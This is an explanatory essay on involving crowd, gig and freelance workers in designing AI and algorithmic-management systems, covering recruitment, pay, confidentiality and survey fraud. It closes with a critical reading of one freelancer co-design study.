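# Participatory design with crowd and gig workers for setting the norms of AI systems that affect them

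## Crowd work, gig work and participatory design

Participatory design, which many researchers call co-design, involves the people affected by a system in designing it. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. Over the past decade, researchers in human-computer interaction have used it with people who earn money through online platforms, such as Uber drivers, designers who find clients on Upwork, and people who label images or answer surveys on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Software, a growing share of it AI, determines much about how these people work, but they rarely help build it. In a typical session, a researcher gathers a few workers, asks them to respond to sketches or data, and tries to learn from the discussion what such software should and should not do.

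Drivers who take part in participatory design sessions know things about a dispatch system that its developers (the engineers, designers and product managers who decide how to build it) do not. But it takes much more than that knowledge to establish a rule that a company ought to follow about how its AI behaves.

Crowd and gig workers are numerous but hard to count. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* cites the World Bank's estimate for 2023 of 154 to 435 million worldwide.

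### How platform workers get their work

Crowd workers do small online tasks, such as drawing a box around a car in a photograph or filling in a questionnaire, and are paid a small amount for each. The tasks are listed on a site such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The task designer, called a "requester" on some platforms, posts the task and sets its price and entry conditions, and workers can accept the task on those terms or decline it. On Mechanical Turk, the task designer can also reject finished work without paying for it.

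Freelancers have more control over their pay. They are self-employed knowledge workers, such as programmers, illustrators or translators, who find clients through Upwork or Fiverr and quote or negotiate their own rates. But they do not control whether clients see them, and the freedom to set a rate is of little use to someone at the bottom of the search results. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes how search rankings and ratings steer job offers, and how people on such marketplaces can stay available for months while invitations stop coming.

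Gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, take jobs one at a time through an app. In ride-hailing, the company sets the fare, software picks the driver, and the driver accepts or declines. Drivers who decline too often can be penalised. *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Uber, where drivers whose acceptance rate fell below 85% could lose their place in the rewards programme. The company also controls access to the work, and a driver whose account is deactivated can suddenly lose their whole income.

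"Platform worker" is the general term for all of these people, but sources use these terms differently. Zhang and colleagues follow an older scheme that counts Upwork and Fiverr as crowd work, along with Mechanical Turk, and keeps "app work" for drivers and couriers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, limits "platform worker" to someone who has, or whom the law deems to have, an employment relationship; its wider term is "person performing platform work". In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, defined "digital platform worker" in its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) to include people of any employment status. The wider sense is more useful for design research because an employed courier and a self-employed courier may well use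 the same interface.

### Three ways AI affects them

Some AI is used for algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, prices, monitors, rates or ends people's work. The clearest current example is companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. The size of the workforce largely explains why. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, Uber had about 26,900 employees in 2018 and at least 3.9 million drivers, or roughly 145 drivers per employee. Algorithmic management has also spread beyond platforms to parcel delivery, hotel cleaning, shops, newsrooms and hospitals.

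Not all of this software is AI as most people now use the word. A rule that suspends anyone whose rating drops below a set figure needs no machine learning. The ILO's convention does not mention AI by name, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* explains, but it applies to automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, whatever technique they use. That scope seems sensible, because a driver who has been locked out usually can't tell whether a neural network or a simple formula made the decision.

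AI can also help freelancers with their work or compete with them for it, often in the same week. For example, a client who once sent a translator only the original text may now send a machine's draft to correct, or decide that the draft is good enough and hire nobody.

Crowd workers also produce data for training and testing some AI systems. For example, a worker might outline pedestrians in street photographs so that a vision system can learn to recognise them, or mark the better of two chatbot answers to help train or test the chatbot. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists online jobs such as data labelling and content moderation, along with taxi driving and delivery, among the work that the new convention covers.

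These relations overlap. A data labeller, for example, works under a platform's ratings and may use a chatbot to get through the instructions faster. But workers learn different things from each relation. A driver can report what happened when the account locked at midnight. A translator can say where machine drafts go wrong but can only guess what clients will do next year. A labeller may never see the finished system, yet knows better than anyone which pictures fitted none of the permitted labels. The same worker can therefore give testimony on one subject and speculate on another in a single session, and readers of the results have to keep the two apart.

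### From union projects to research sessions

Participatory design began with trade unions. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest in the country, worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study planning and data processing from the employees' point of view. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975) described it in *The Trade Unions* as Norway's first major research project that a union had conducted without the employers. Similar projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS) and Denmark (DUE). The question behind this work was whether knowledge of new technology could give unions more influence over working conditions, as Göransdotter (2024) puts it for the later UTOPIA project.

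UTOPIA (1981–1986) is the project that later designers remember. It dealt with newspaper production at a time when computers threatened the printing trades. According to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011), unions and researchers had concluded from earlier projects that bargaining over machines designed by others left them too little room to negotiate, because the machines already ruled out the kind of work the unions wanted. The unions therefore set out to develop their own technology. About fifteen people took part, including computer scientists, activists and officials from unions that represented some 120,000 skilled workers in the newspaper and printing industries.

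*Co-operative Design*, a 2000 retrospective by UTOPIA researchers Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes a laboratory where graphic workers laid out newspaper pages using mock-ups of equipment that did not yet exist. The mouse was a piece of wood, the laser printer was cardboard and the menus were paper. Few people can specify a computer system in the abstract, but a typographer soon notices what is missing when trying to crop a picture with a mock-up. The group used these exercises to write requirements for a system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing, and studied a pilot installation at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*.

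Lundin reports that after the requirements were published in 1983, workers used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations. This work had considerable institutional support. A 1976 Swedish law on co-determination gave employees a right to take part in company decisions, and a tax on employers' wage bills paid for the research centre that housed the project.

Even so, UTOPIA changed less than its founders hoped. Bødker and colleagues acknowledge that management opposed the union's proposals, the union opposed management's technology, and the work did not really become more rewarding at the time. Lundin adds that a lack of cooperation among unions ended hopes for a new Scandinavian model for technology. He also cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than their British and American counterparts. But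 strong unions and favorable laws might have produced the same result without UTOPIA.

By then, designers were using the method without its political aims. "We have become more of designers than of politicians," Bødker and colleagues wrote of their own circle. *Revisiting Worker-Centered Design* (Ma, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift across the field, from democratising the workplace to democratising innovation.

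Platform work removes most of what remained of participatory design's original setting. Drivers in one city may never meet, the company often denies that it employs them, and in many places no union represents them. This changes both how participants are recruited and what happens to the results. In UTOPIA, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union appointed a group to follow the project, and the workers in the laboratory were its members. An academic who wants to talk to drivers usually has to advertise and take whoever replies, and those people speak only for themselves. There may also be no collective bargaining in which to use the results, and the usual product is a research paper.

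Ma and colleagues conclude that most such research has involved workers in design but has rarely led to change outside the study. They blame short academic projects and the absence of other interested parties. The exceptions they name include Turkopticon and Dynamo, two tools that researchers built for workers on Mechanical Turk. Methods such as cardboard mock-ups and role play carried over to platforms well enough, but there was no longer an organisation to choose the participants and then use what they made.

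European law may give workers back a little say. Under the Platform Work Directive, companies must seek the views of workers and their representatives when they assess how automated systems handle personal data. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how automated decisions affect people, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. These requirements have little practical effect for now, because all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

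### Values, preferences and norms

A second tradition, value-sensitive design, gives designers a framework for bringing human values such as privacy or fairness into technology throughout its development. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts, which can be illustrated with software that suspends drivers. A conceptual investigation identifies whom the software affects and in what circumstances, including drivers, passengers, and drivers' families, who never use the app. An empirical investigation finds out what those people need and care about. A technical investigation examines how features of the software, such as an instant lock with no contact address, support or violate those values. The framework does not require designers to share any decisions. All 17 participants in Sadek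 and colleagues' four workshops were AI researchers, which suited a study of toolkits for developers but would be unusual in the union tradition. Philosophers also object that learning what people value does not settle which values should prevail.

People in a design session tend to express preferences, values and norms together. A preference is what someone would choose. A driver whose account is locked without warning, for example, would choose a system that warned her first. A value is something a person holds to be important. Asked why she wants a warning, the driver may answer that nobody should lose a living without a hearing, which shows that she values fair treatment, probably well beyond this one app. A norm is a rule about what a system should do or may not do. The driver states a norm if she adds that no platform should close an account until a human has reviewed the case. That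 rule covers other drivers too and binds the company, and an auditor could check whether the company follows it.

None of these necessarily follows from the one before. The dislike might come from fear of missing rent rather than a sense of unfairness. It might also depend on the situation, since a driver whose account has just been taken over by a thief wants it locked instantly. And human review isn't the only way to treat workers fairly. A week's notice, written reasons, pay during the suspension or a quick appeal would also do so.

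The two new legal texts set quite different norms. Article 10(5) of the EU directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account. This goes further than the driver's view, because she spoke only of closing accounts and the directive also covers temporary locks. Article 15 of the ILO convention requires less. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them and, "as appropriate", a review of a suspension or deactivation, with "appropriate human involvement". That wording appears to let software close an account on its own, as long as the driver can get a review on request. Both rules serve fair treatment to some degree. To learn which one the driver would accept, a researcher would have to ask her whether the review must come before the lock or can come after it.

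## Recruiting, paying and protecting the workers who take part

A researcher can ask a driver whether human review should come before or after an account lock only if the driver sees the invitation, meets the entry conditions, finds the pay worth her time and trusts the researcher with what she says. If the study runs for months, she also has to keep coming back. Each of these conditions excludes a particular kind of person. Twelve or thirty people are too few to show how common an opinion is, however they are recruited. But excluding people can keep an opinion out of the study altogether, and recruiting more people in the same way won't bring it in.

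### From invitation to session

Researchers can reach freelancers by hiring them. For *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*, Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026) posted a job on Upwork and drew 111 applicants. They required applicants to be adults with at least a year of freelancing and proficient English, and selected 11 women and 16 men. They do not say how many applicants met the requirements or how they chose among those who did. The 27 participants worked in a good range of trades, from programming and design to recruitment and translation. Their ages varied less, with an average of 30 and a maximum of 39.

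The listing could reach only people looking for work on Upwork at the time. It missed freelancers whose accounts the platform had closed, and probably most of those with enough regular clients to ignore new listings. The language requirement excluded people who work entirely in other languages. The topic may have put off others, since Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strong sceptics of AI. An illustrator who has lost most of her clients to image generators, for example, has little reason to help design a better one. The finding that these freelancers want AI in a supporting role therefore comes from people who were already willing to give it some role. The researchers were also their clients, on a site where ratings affect later job offers, which gave the freelancers a reason to be agreeable.

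Prolific lets researchers recruit by occupation. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* to compare what workers and developers want from AI. They selected US workers by the type of job they reported, removed those who failed attention checks (questions that catch careless readers), and asked how familiar people were with particular tasks in their occupation. This left 202 workers. From a pool of 2,078 tasks in 209 occupations, the researchers kept only the 171 tasks, in 22 occupations, that at least three participants called very or extremely familiar.

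These 202 people filled in the survey as crowd workers, but the questions were about their occupations. Their answers show what people in ordinary jobs who also use Prolific want from AI at work, but reveal little about what crowd workers want from the systems that list, price and check their tasks.

The 197 developers in the same study had to use AI at least weekly, work in coding, technical writing or systems administration, and have engineering or research as their main function. Managers did not qualify, although they often decide what a product should do. Most of the developers were software, data, infrastructure or machine-learning engineers. The criteria required using AI but not building it, so "developer" here means a technical worker who may or may not have helped build an AI system.

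Some crowd workers are much harder to find. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, wanted people who label violent or hateful material for AI safety, or who try to provoke a model into producing it. They posted on LinkedIn and Reddit, including a forum for Mechanical Turk workers, and asked participants to refer others. Some of the task designers in the study also helped to recruit workers through their own tasks. The final sample had 11 crowd workers, 15 task designers and 3 platform employees. Five people came through LinkedIn, three through Reddit and 21 through referrals. (The paper gives these as figures for the 26 workers and task designers, but they add up to all 29 participants.)

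Referrals can reach people who would never answer an advertisement, though acquaintances tend to have similar circumstances. Recruiting through task designers is more awkward, because workers may hesitate to criticise someone who recently paid them, even in private. Task designers who volunteer to help with a study of risk warnings also probably write better warnings than most, so their workers' experiences may not be typical.

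Qian and colleagues also note that their sample probably overrepresents people who stayed in this work. Anyone who quit because of what they saw is missing, and those people may have the strongest views on what a warning should contain. The researchers stopped recruiting workers and task designers when further interviews produced no new themes. This is a common and sensible rule for interview studies, but meeting it shows only that the people the researchers could reach had little new to add.

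For *Stakeholder-Centered AI Design*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2023) looked for drivers in Chicago through Facebook, Reddit, word of mouth and emails from partner organisations. Drivers had to be active on Uber and willing to download and share their Uber records, because the sessions used charts of each driver's own work. Twelve drivers took part, ten of them men, and their average age was 44. Seven were white, four Asian and one Hispanic. Eleven had worked for ride-hailing platforms for at least two years, and ten said they relied on the income for basic needs.

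Drivers had to be active because Uber supplied location data for only the previous 30 days. But this excluded every driver whose account Uber had already closed, and those drivers know the most about deactivation. The request for data probably also discouraged drivers who were uneasy about showing a stranger where they had been all month.

### What participants earned

Pay varied a great deal among the four studies.

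| Study | Activity | Payment | Reported time | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imteyaz and colleagues | Live group session | $20 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Imteyaz and colleagues | Online discussion on Slack | $10 plus bonuses | Three months, hours not reported | Unknown |
| Qian and colleagues | Individual session | $30 | About 60 minutes | About $30 |
| Ranjit and colleagues | Survey | By the hour | Not needed | $11 |
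| Zhang and colleagues | Individual session | $90 | Two hours on average | About $45 |

The drivers' $45 did not cover the time they spent downloading their records. The freelancers' $10 over three months comes to less than a dollar a week before bonuses. All 27 joined the Slack phase, but joining took far less time than reading other people's proposals for three months would.

Low pay tends to drive away people who can earn more elsewhere and people who cannot afford to work an hour for little or nothing. Those who stay have time to spare, care about the subject or hope for something else, such as a good review from a client. The strength of this effect depends on where the freelancers lived, since $20 is worth much more in some countries than in others, but the study's demographic table does not list countries. The bonuses would have kept some people involved, though a bonus for engagement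 also favours people who write quickly and often.

Ranjit and colleagues paid workers and developers the same $11 an hour. That rate is much further below a US software engineer's normal pay than a clerk's. The developers who accepted it may therefore be less typical of their profession than the workers were of theirs.

Researchers can check the pay they offer against what participants usually earn. One crowd worker told Qian and colleagues that reviewing harmful content paid $12.50 an hour, and several thought it should pay between $30 and $50. The study paid $30, the bottom of that range, for an hour of talking about the material rather than looking at it. For drivers, the comparison should include the fares they miss while taking part, which may be higher on a Friday night than on a Tuesday morning.

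### Fear, confidentiality and research fatigue

Payment does little to reassure a worker who thinks she could lose her account for talking. In CASTAC's *Platform Workers' Organizing Diaries*, a 2026 article on a blog run by anthropologists of technology, three Indian union organisers set out what they want from researchers. One of them, Javed, who delivers for apps in Delhi and organises for the Rajdhani App Worker Union, says many riders are afraid that the company will block or deactivate them if they speak up. He does not say how often companies do this, but fear alone can keep a rider away from a research session, and the most frightened riders may well have the most to report.

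Qian and colleagues met each participant alone to make it safer to talk. Workers never shared a session with task designers or platform staff, and the researchers passed on selected remarks without names. They also used placeholders instead of real hateful text to avoid exposing participants to more harmful content.

Published details about participants can also reveal who they are. In their main table of workers, Qian and colleagues give only a participant number, the word "crowdworker" and a range of years. Zhang and colleagues list each driver's exact age, race, gender, education, household size and apps. Uber has its own records of its Chicago drivers and handles their requests for data, so it could in principle work out who some of the twelve were. Leaving out names therefore protects participants much less from the company than from strangers. Readers need some of these details to judge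 the sample, but age bands and separate totals for the other details would have told them almost as much.

Some workers want their names known. Manju Goel, who has organised workers at more than 20 platform companies, asks researchers to highlight workers' stories and invite them when the results come out. She says that seeing your picture in the newspaper means a lot if you live in a slum. Javed, however, wants workers' identities kept safe. A blanket promise of anonymity can't satisfy both, so researchers should ask each participant whether they want to be named, and ask again once there is a draft to look at. CASTAC's article came close to this, as the three organisers received translations to approve before publication.

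The article also warns of research fatigue, the exhaustion of workers and organisers who get repeated interview requests. All three organisers still welcome researchers, but on better terms. Javed would like them to study how apps calculate earnings and incentives, explain it to riders and share their findings. Abdul Nayeem, of the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union, wants research questions to keep up with workers' changing concerns, such as what delivery drones will do to jobs. Goel asks researchers to teach skills that organisers can use afterwards, such as making posters, using AI tools and speaking basic English. She also suggests paying organisers a small monthly sum for a while or including them in projects as collaborators, and she wants researchers to stay in touch after the project ends.

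However, Goel also says that unions are clever at getting researchers to work for them and often give them too much to do. Three organisers in one country can't speak for platform workers everywhere, but most of what they ask for takes little money or effort, and sharing results takes almost none. Fatigue is also a problem for the research, because researchers keep asking the organisers who answer emails, while other workers never hear from anyone.

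### Individuals and representatives

The workers in all four studies spoke only for themselves. A representative has to report back to other workers, who can replace her, and she can accept a compromise on their behalf. Suppose a platform offers full pay during a suspension if human review can wait until after the account is locked. Separate interviews with twelve drivers would collect their individual opinions of the offer, but a union could put it to a vote and then hold the company to the result.

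Nayeem's union campaigned successfully for a rule that dispatch apps must show drivers the drop-off location. It also spent nearly three years winning a law for platform workers in the state of Telangana.

But relying on representatives also leaves out some workers and views. Javed says many riders don't know what a union is or how it could help them, and some think they are better off working alone. A representative may also have good reasons to play down a disagreement among members, even if an interviewer would want to hear about it.

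From 2021, Zhang and colleagues paid the co-founder of the Independent Drivers Guild of Illinois to advise on their study with drivers. He proposed a tool that would plan a driver's week, pointed them to Chicago's public data on ride-hailing trips, and helped choose which early chart to develop. An organiser thus influenced the design before any of the twelve drivers saw it. He had a real say in the research, more than most projects offer, although the researchers, not the participating drivers, had chosen him.

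Workers can also do the research themselves. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Papers and Reports* describes a method in which data workers become community researchers and shape the design, interpretation and framing of a study. These workers aren't elected either, but they have a say in the conclusions, which interviewees rarely do.

Individual interviews are probably better for finding out what goes wrong, because people can describe a bad night at work without having to agree on a position. An organisation has a stronger claim to say which rule workers would accept, provided it can show that it asked its members.

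### Impostors and AI-written answers

Online recruitment can also let in people who are not the workers they claim to be, and answers that came from a chatbot. The best evidence on chatbot use comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved its help, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher, since most of these workers also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers did not collect.

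In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference, which is a problem for anyone studying values. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Higher rewards were associated with more AI help, so better pay, though fair, does not protect against it.

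The choice of platform seems to matter more. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute privacy survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They found signs of AI-written text from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. The groups had only about 50 people each, and the researchers inferred AI use from traces such as pasted text, but these limitations don't explain such a wide gap. When they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

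Fully automated respondents are a separate problem, and how common they are is unsettled because estimates conflict. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that AI agents could get into online surveys, objects that outsiders cannot check the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates, with between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failing its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Both studies found large differences between platforms.

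The survey by Ranjit and colleagues ran on one of the safer platforms, but its format was vulnerable because an AI can fill in a rating scale as easily as a person can, and participants can claim to be familiar with a task in one click. The developers also had to be regular AI users to qualify, and Sehgal and colleagues found that heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to use it on studies. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reports AI-generated answers in two surveys on Prolific. Even so, a modest share of AI-generated answers would be unlikely to create a large difference between workers and developers. In one simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, AI help with 10% of answers reduced an effect only from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

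Freelancers in the Slack phase could also have submitted opinions written by a chatbot. They wrote in their own time, earned bonuses for engagement and had recently had a tutorial on generating text with ChatGPT. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but it would have been hard to notice.

Live sessions make it harder for impostors to take part, but do not keep them all out. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, a study of young adults in Jamaica and the United Kingdom, researchers suspected that seven people in their first two online UK focus groups were impostors. These participants gave vague answers, seemed not to know British supermarkets and kept asking when they would be paid. The researchers did not exclude anyone solely for showing an interest in money or keeping their camera off, which seems right, since many honest participants need the money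 and dislike cameras. *A call for action on imposter participants*, an editorial on mental health research, warns that impostors can also look up answers during an interview. Both sources concern health, but a paid online session advertised on Reddit carries much the same risk.

To reduce the risk, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* that researchers run a short first study and invite back only those who gave good answers. Checking identity documents is more direct, but *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* notes that this must be weighed against privacy and inclusion. A driver who is afraid of losing her account may not want to send a stranger her licence. The Uber records that Zhang and colleagues required would have been hard to fake, so requiring them would have kept out people posing as drivers, though it probably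 kept out wary drivers too. Studies that don't need such records could get much of the same assurance by asking a driver to open the app on camera for a minute, without recording it.

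## How freelancers' co-design sessions run, and what one series found

Imteyaz and colleagues met their 27 freelancers on Zoom in April and May 2024 and continued the discussion on Slack, a workplace chat service, from June to August. They wanted to know how generative AI could help freelancers work with one another. Freelancers already bid for large jobs together, subcontract parts of their work, swap advice and sometimes organise against a platform. A writer and a designer might work together for just two weeks, but according to the researchers, most AI tools suit either one person working alone or a team inside a company.

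The series consisted of seven Zoom sessions, each with a moderator and, by the researchers' account, four or five freelancers. Seven groups of that size would need at least 28 people, so either one group was smaller or someone attended twice. The paper does not report how long the sessions lasted or how the moderators worded their questions, which makes some of the answers harder to judge.

### Complaining, imagining and planning

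The sessions followed a method called the Future Workshop. It began in Berlin in the 1960s, when experts planned housing estates and power stations and citizens had little say. Robert Jungk, a writer on the future, and his colleague Norbert Müllert wanted people to be able to express their wishes as well as their complaints. Weh, Kinne and Popp (2025) give the motto as "turning those affected into those involved" in *Digital Future Workshops*.

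Participants first say what is wrong, then imagine it fixed, and then ask what is feasible. This order protects unusual ideas, which people usually drop if they discuss cost early. *Future Workshop*, a guide from the Thünen Institute, a German federal research institute, says organisers must keep phrases like "That's impossible!" out of the middle phase.

*Future Workshop* (2017), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of participation methods, describes the steps of such a workshop. In the critique phase, people write complaints on cards, sort them on a pin board and pick the most important. In the fantasy phase, they turn each complaint into its opposite and build on that, perhaps with a role play or a fairy tale. In the implementation phase, they compare the ideas with real conditions, choose the best one and agree who will do what, where, when and how.

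Imteyaz and colleagues began with a short tutorial that introduced common AI tools, demonstrated ChatGPT for text and OpenAI's DALL·E for images, and gave everyone time to try them. In the critique phase, each group of freelancers listed their frustrations with AI when working together and illustrated them with gloomy DALL·E pictures.

The second phase started from that list. The moderator asked what an ideal tool would do, how freelancers would use it and what might go wrong. Participants made pictures of their tools with DALL·E, showed them to the group and revised them after comments. In the third phase, they compared the problems with the imagined tools and looked for ways to get from the problems to the tools, while the moderator asked about immediate next steps and likely obstacles. The researchers collected the pictures and transcripts after each phase.

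The third phase suits this subject least because freelancers cannot rebuild ChatGPT in the way that residents who want a playground can petition their council. The published findings contain principles for a future tool but no plan with names and dates. Involve's *Future Workshop*, a guide from a British charity for public participation, advises organisers to monitor the action plan afterwards and hold more workshops if necessary. This advice assumes that someone at the workshop can act on the plan.

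### Pictures as probes

Researchers usually prepare their probes in advance, as photographs, sketches or kits of objects, so participants can respond only to futures the researchers have already thought of. With DALL·E, a freelancer who could not draw could type a sentence, show the others the resulting image and reword the sentence when they objected.

Imteyaz and colleagues publish three successive pictures from one group. The first is mostly abstract technology, with people at the edges. In the second, a robot works as an equal member of the team. In the third, people make the decisions in the foreground and the AI helps in the background. The researchers interpret the series as the group gradually working out what it wanted. An engineer in the study said his own picture was "not exactly what I expected" but close enough to improve with more detail.

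A picture can also help someone who has no settled view. One software developer asked for a picture of a future in which AI codes itself and needs no human, because he did not know what the next 20 or 40 years would bring and wanted to see one possibility. Other groups drew things they feared, including an AI that rejects potential teammates on its own.

### Three months on Slack

On Slack, a moderator posted a summary of the problems, imagined tools and strategies from all the sessions, with a folder of every picture. Freelancers commented on the strengths and weaknesses of each proposal, and the researchers tagged whoever had proposed an idea to ask more about it. This let people in different time zones take part when it suited them and see what the other groups had proposed.

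It should also have helped with ideas that come too late in a live session, because a Slack thread stays open for weeks. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, studied groups that kept talking while an image generator worked on their last prompt. Anything they thought of in the meantime was left out of the next picture unless somebody raised it again later.

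Imteyaz and colleagues do not report how many comments people wrote, which quotations came from Slack or whether anyone changed their mind, so it is unclear how much Slack added to the findings. The freelancers were also responding to the moderator's summary, so they were unlikely to return to ideas it omitted and could have assumed that the other groups had already agreed on those it included.

A long gap between sessions is more useful if participants do something relevant during it. Krzewińska and Dzimińska (2025, *Evaluation of a University Project Using the Future Workshop Method*) held the critique phase with 14 project members in June 2023 and the other two phases in December. In the six months between, the participants got more practical experience of the kind of project they were criticising. Freelancers could have used a similar gap to write a joint bid with AI and report back on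 how it went.

### What the freelancers said

Many complained that AI gave generic answers. One man had used it for a medical school presentation and found that it would "keep going on with the script" where a person would have reacted to an unexpected reply. The engineer, who also teaches other freelancers, said its examples did not fit where his learners lived, so he still had to find his own. A data scientist said ChatGPT "assumes something on its own" and then wastes his time with the wrong solution. A data analyst preferred Reddit because the people answering there had faced the same problem.

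The freelancers also worried about relying on AI too much. The engineer admitted he now tries every task in ChatGPT before thinking about it: "I'm no longer relying on my own sense". A content writer said that freelancers who use these tools "all are producing the same content" and have stopped trying to learn. A social media worker knew people who never check the AI's output.

Freelancers can lose work when AI gives different people similar output. A web developer said that ChatGPT's proposals are so alike that clients spot them at a glance, and that some job posts forbid AI-written proposals. She also wondered how she could know that ChatGPT would not give her client's text to someone else. A graphic designer had the same worry about images, because two nearly identical pictures leave "doubt about where it originated".

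Imteyaz and colleagues describe this as a risk of plagiarism and a loss of creative agency, or control over one's own creative work. They connect it to AI companies training models on people's work without consent. That is a serious grievance, but it comes mainly from the researchers' discussion. The freelancers they quote worried about duplicates and what clients would think.

Participants wanted future AI to fill gaps in a team's skills and leave the important decisions to people. The software developer imagined ChatGPT as a "fourth player" that supplies figures in the background while three humans talk. A project manager wanted to choose her own projects and schedule her own tasks. A freelance virtual assistant wanted a human coordinator to keep everyone focused. The project manager gave a good reason for having one, which is that an AI can draw a group chat away from its original question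 by bringing up a new topic.

The researchers call this vision "auxiliary AI" and draw three principles from it. A tool should work for people with and without technical skills, it should assist the team without leading it, and a human coordinator should manage the tool's part in the work.

### From complaints to recommendations

Some of Imteyaz and colleagues' design recommendations follow closely from what the freelancers said. They propose a dashboard where the coordinator can monitor the AI and filter out irrelevant suggestions. AI suggestions should appear only when a person asks for them, and less prominently than human messages. Teammates should be able to write prompts together, with visual templates for those who are not technical. The tool should also credit reused content, record who contributed what, and let people correct it when it gets their style wrong.

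"Productive friction" has weaker support. The researchers use the term for features that slow the AI down or make it less seamless, to give a team time to think and argue. For example, a tool might ask each teammate for an estimate before showing its own. In the abstract, the researchers attribute the wish for this friction to the freelancers, but in the discussion they present it as their own argument. No freelancer they quote uses the phrase or asks for a slower tool, and none uses the word "auxiliary" either.

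Several freelancers wanted more speed. The data scientist objected that ChatGPT failed at "giving quicker solutions", which he took to be its whole purpose. The project manager liked the idea of an AI that tracks her work and answers her colleagues' questions about it, because she could work without interruption. That would save time by reducing conversation between colleagues, which is roughly the opposite of what the researchers recommend. Friction may still be a sensible remedy for people who have stopped checking the AI's answers, but a moderator could have asked the freelancers whether they would accept it when a deadline was close.

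### How far the sessions shaped the answers

The tutorial gave people with uneven experience something in common to discuss. It also showed them ChatGPT and DALL·E shortly before they had to criticise AI, and many of their complaints name ChatGPT. The critique phase is for raising problems, so it cannot show whether participants thought the tools did more harm than good. The moderators' wording may also have influenced them. Two of the quoted freelancers raised different problems, but both spoke of an "undesirable" use or feature of AI, which suggests that a moderator had asked for one.

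The theory behind the study is a larger influence. It comes from Herbert Marcuse, the German-American philosopher who wrote *One-Dimensional Man*. Marcuse used the term "technological rationality" for the way modern technology puts efficiency and control first, until people can hardly imagine living any other way. Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the freelancers are resisting it, but the theory makes it difficult for any answer to count against that conclusion. Under the theory, complaints about AI can be interpreted as resistance to efficiency, and praise for its speed as a sign that freelancers have absorbed the logic of efficiency without noticing.

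The theory also affects how the paper presents quotations. The researchers add explanations in square brackets to many of them, often turning a remark about using AI into one about working together. When the social media worker says that people over-rely on AI, the researchers specify in brackets that these people are freelancers who are collaborating. The man with the medical school presentation says the group would "pitch to their physician and their attorney", which sounds like an audience, but the paper describes him as collaborating with freelancers in medicine and law. The researchers heard the whole conversation and may have had good reasons for each addition, but readers would need longer extracts, including the moderators' questions, to check.

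The researchers in their lab also had hopes for AI. During the sessions, Northeastern University's *Northeastern researcher creates AI tools that help gig workers solve problems* (2024) publicised the AI tools that Saiph Savage, one of the study's authors, was developing to help gig workers organise. These hopes may have made the team quick to interpret an ambiguous remark as being about collective action. But the lab has also published results that fit those hopes less well. In a study by Curtis, Cooper and Savage (2024), gig workers imagined AI as a manager as well as a secretary.

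Researchers who work this way can reasonably reply that they state their premise openly. Imteyaz and colleagues say they built critical theory into the sessions so that freelancers could question how AI usually works. *Dream the Dream* (2026), a Future Workshop study of how LGBTQ+ and cisgender people might communicate in virtual worlds, likewise starts from the premise that digital systems are biased and examines what is missing from the technology agenda. People who have only seen chatbots may also need a push to imagine anything else. These points defend the method well as a way of generating ideas, but less well as evidence of what freelancers wanted before researchers prompted them.

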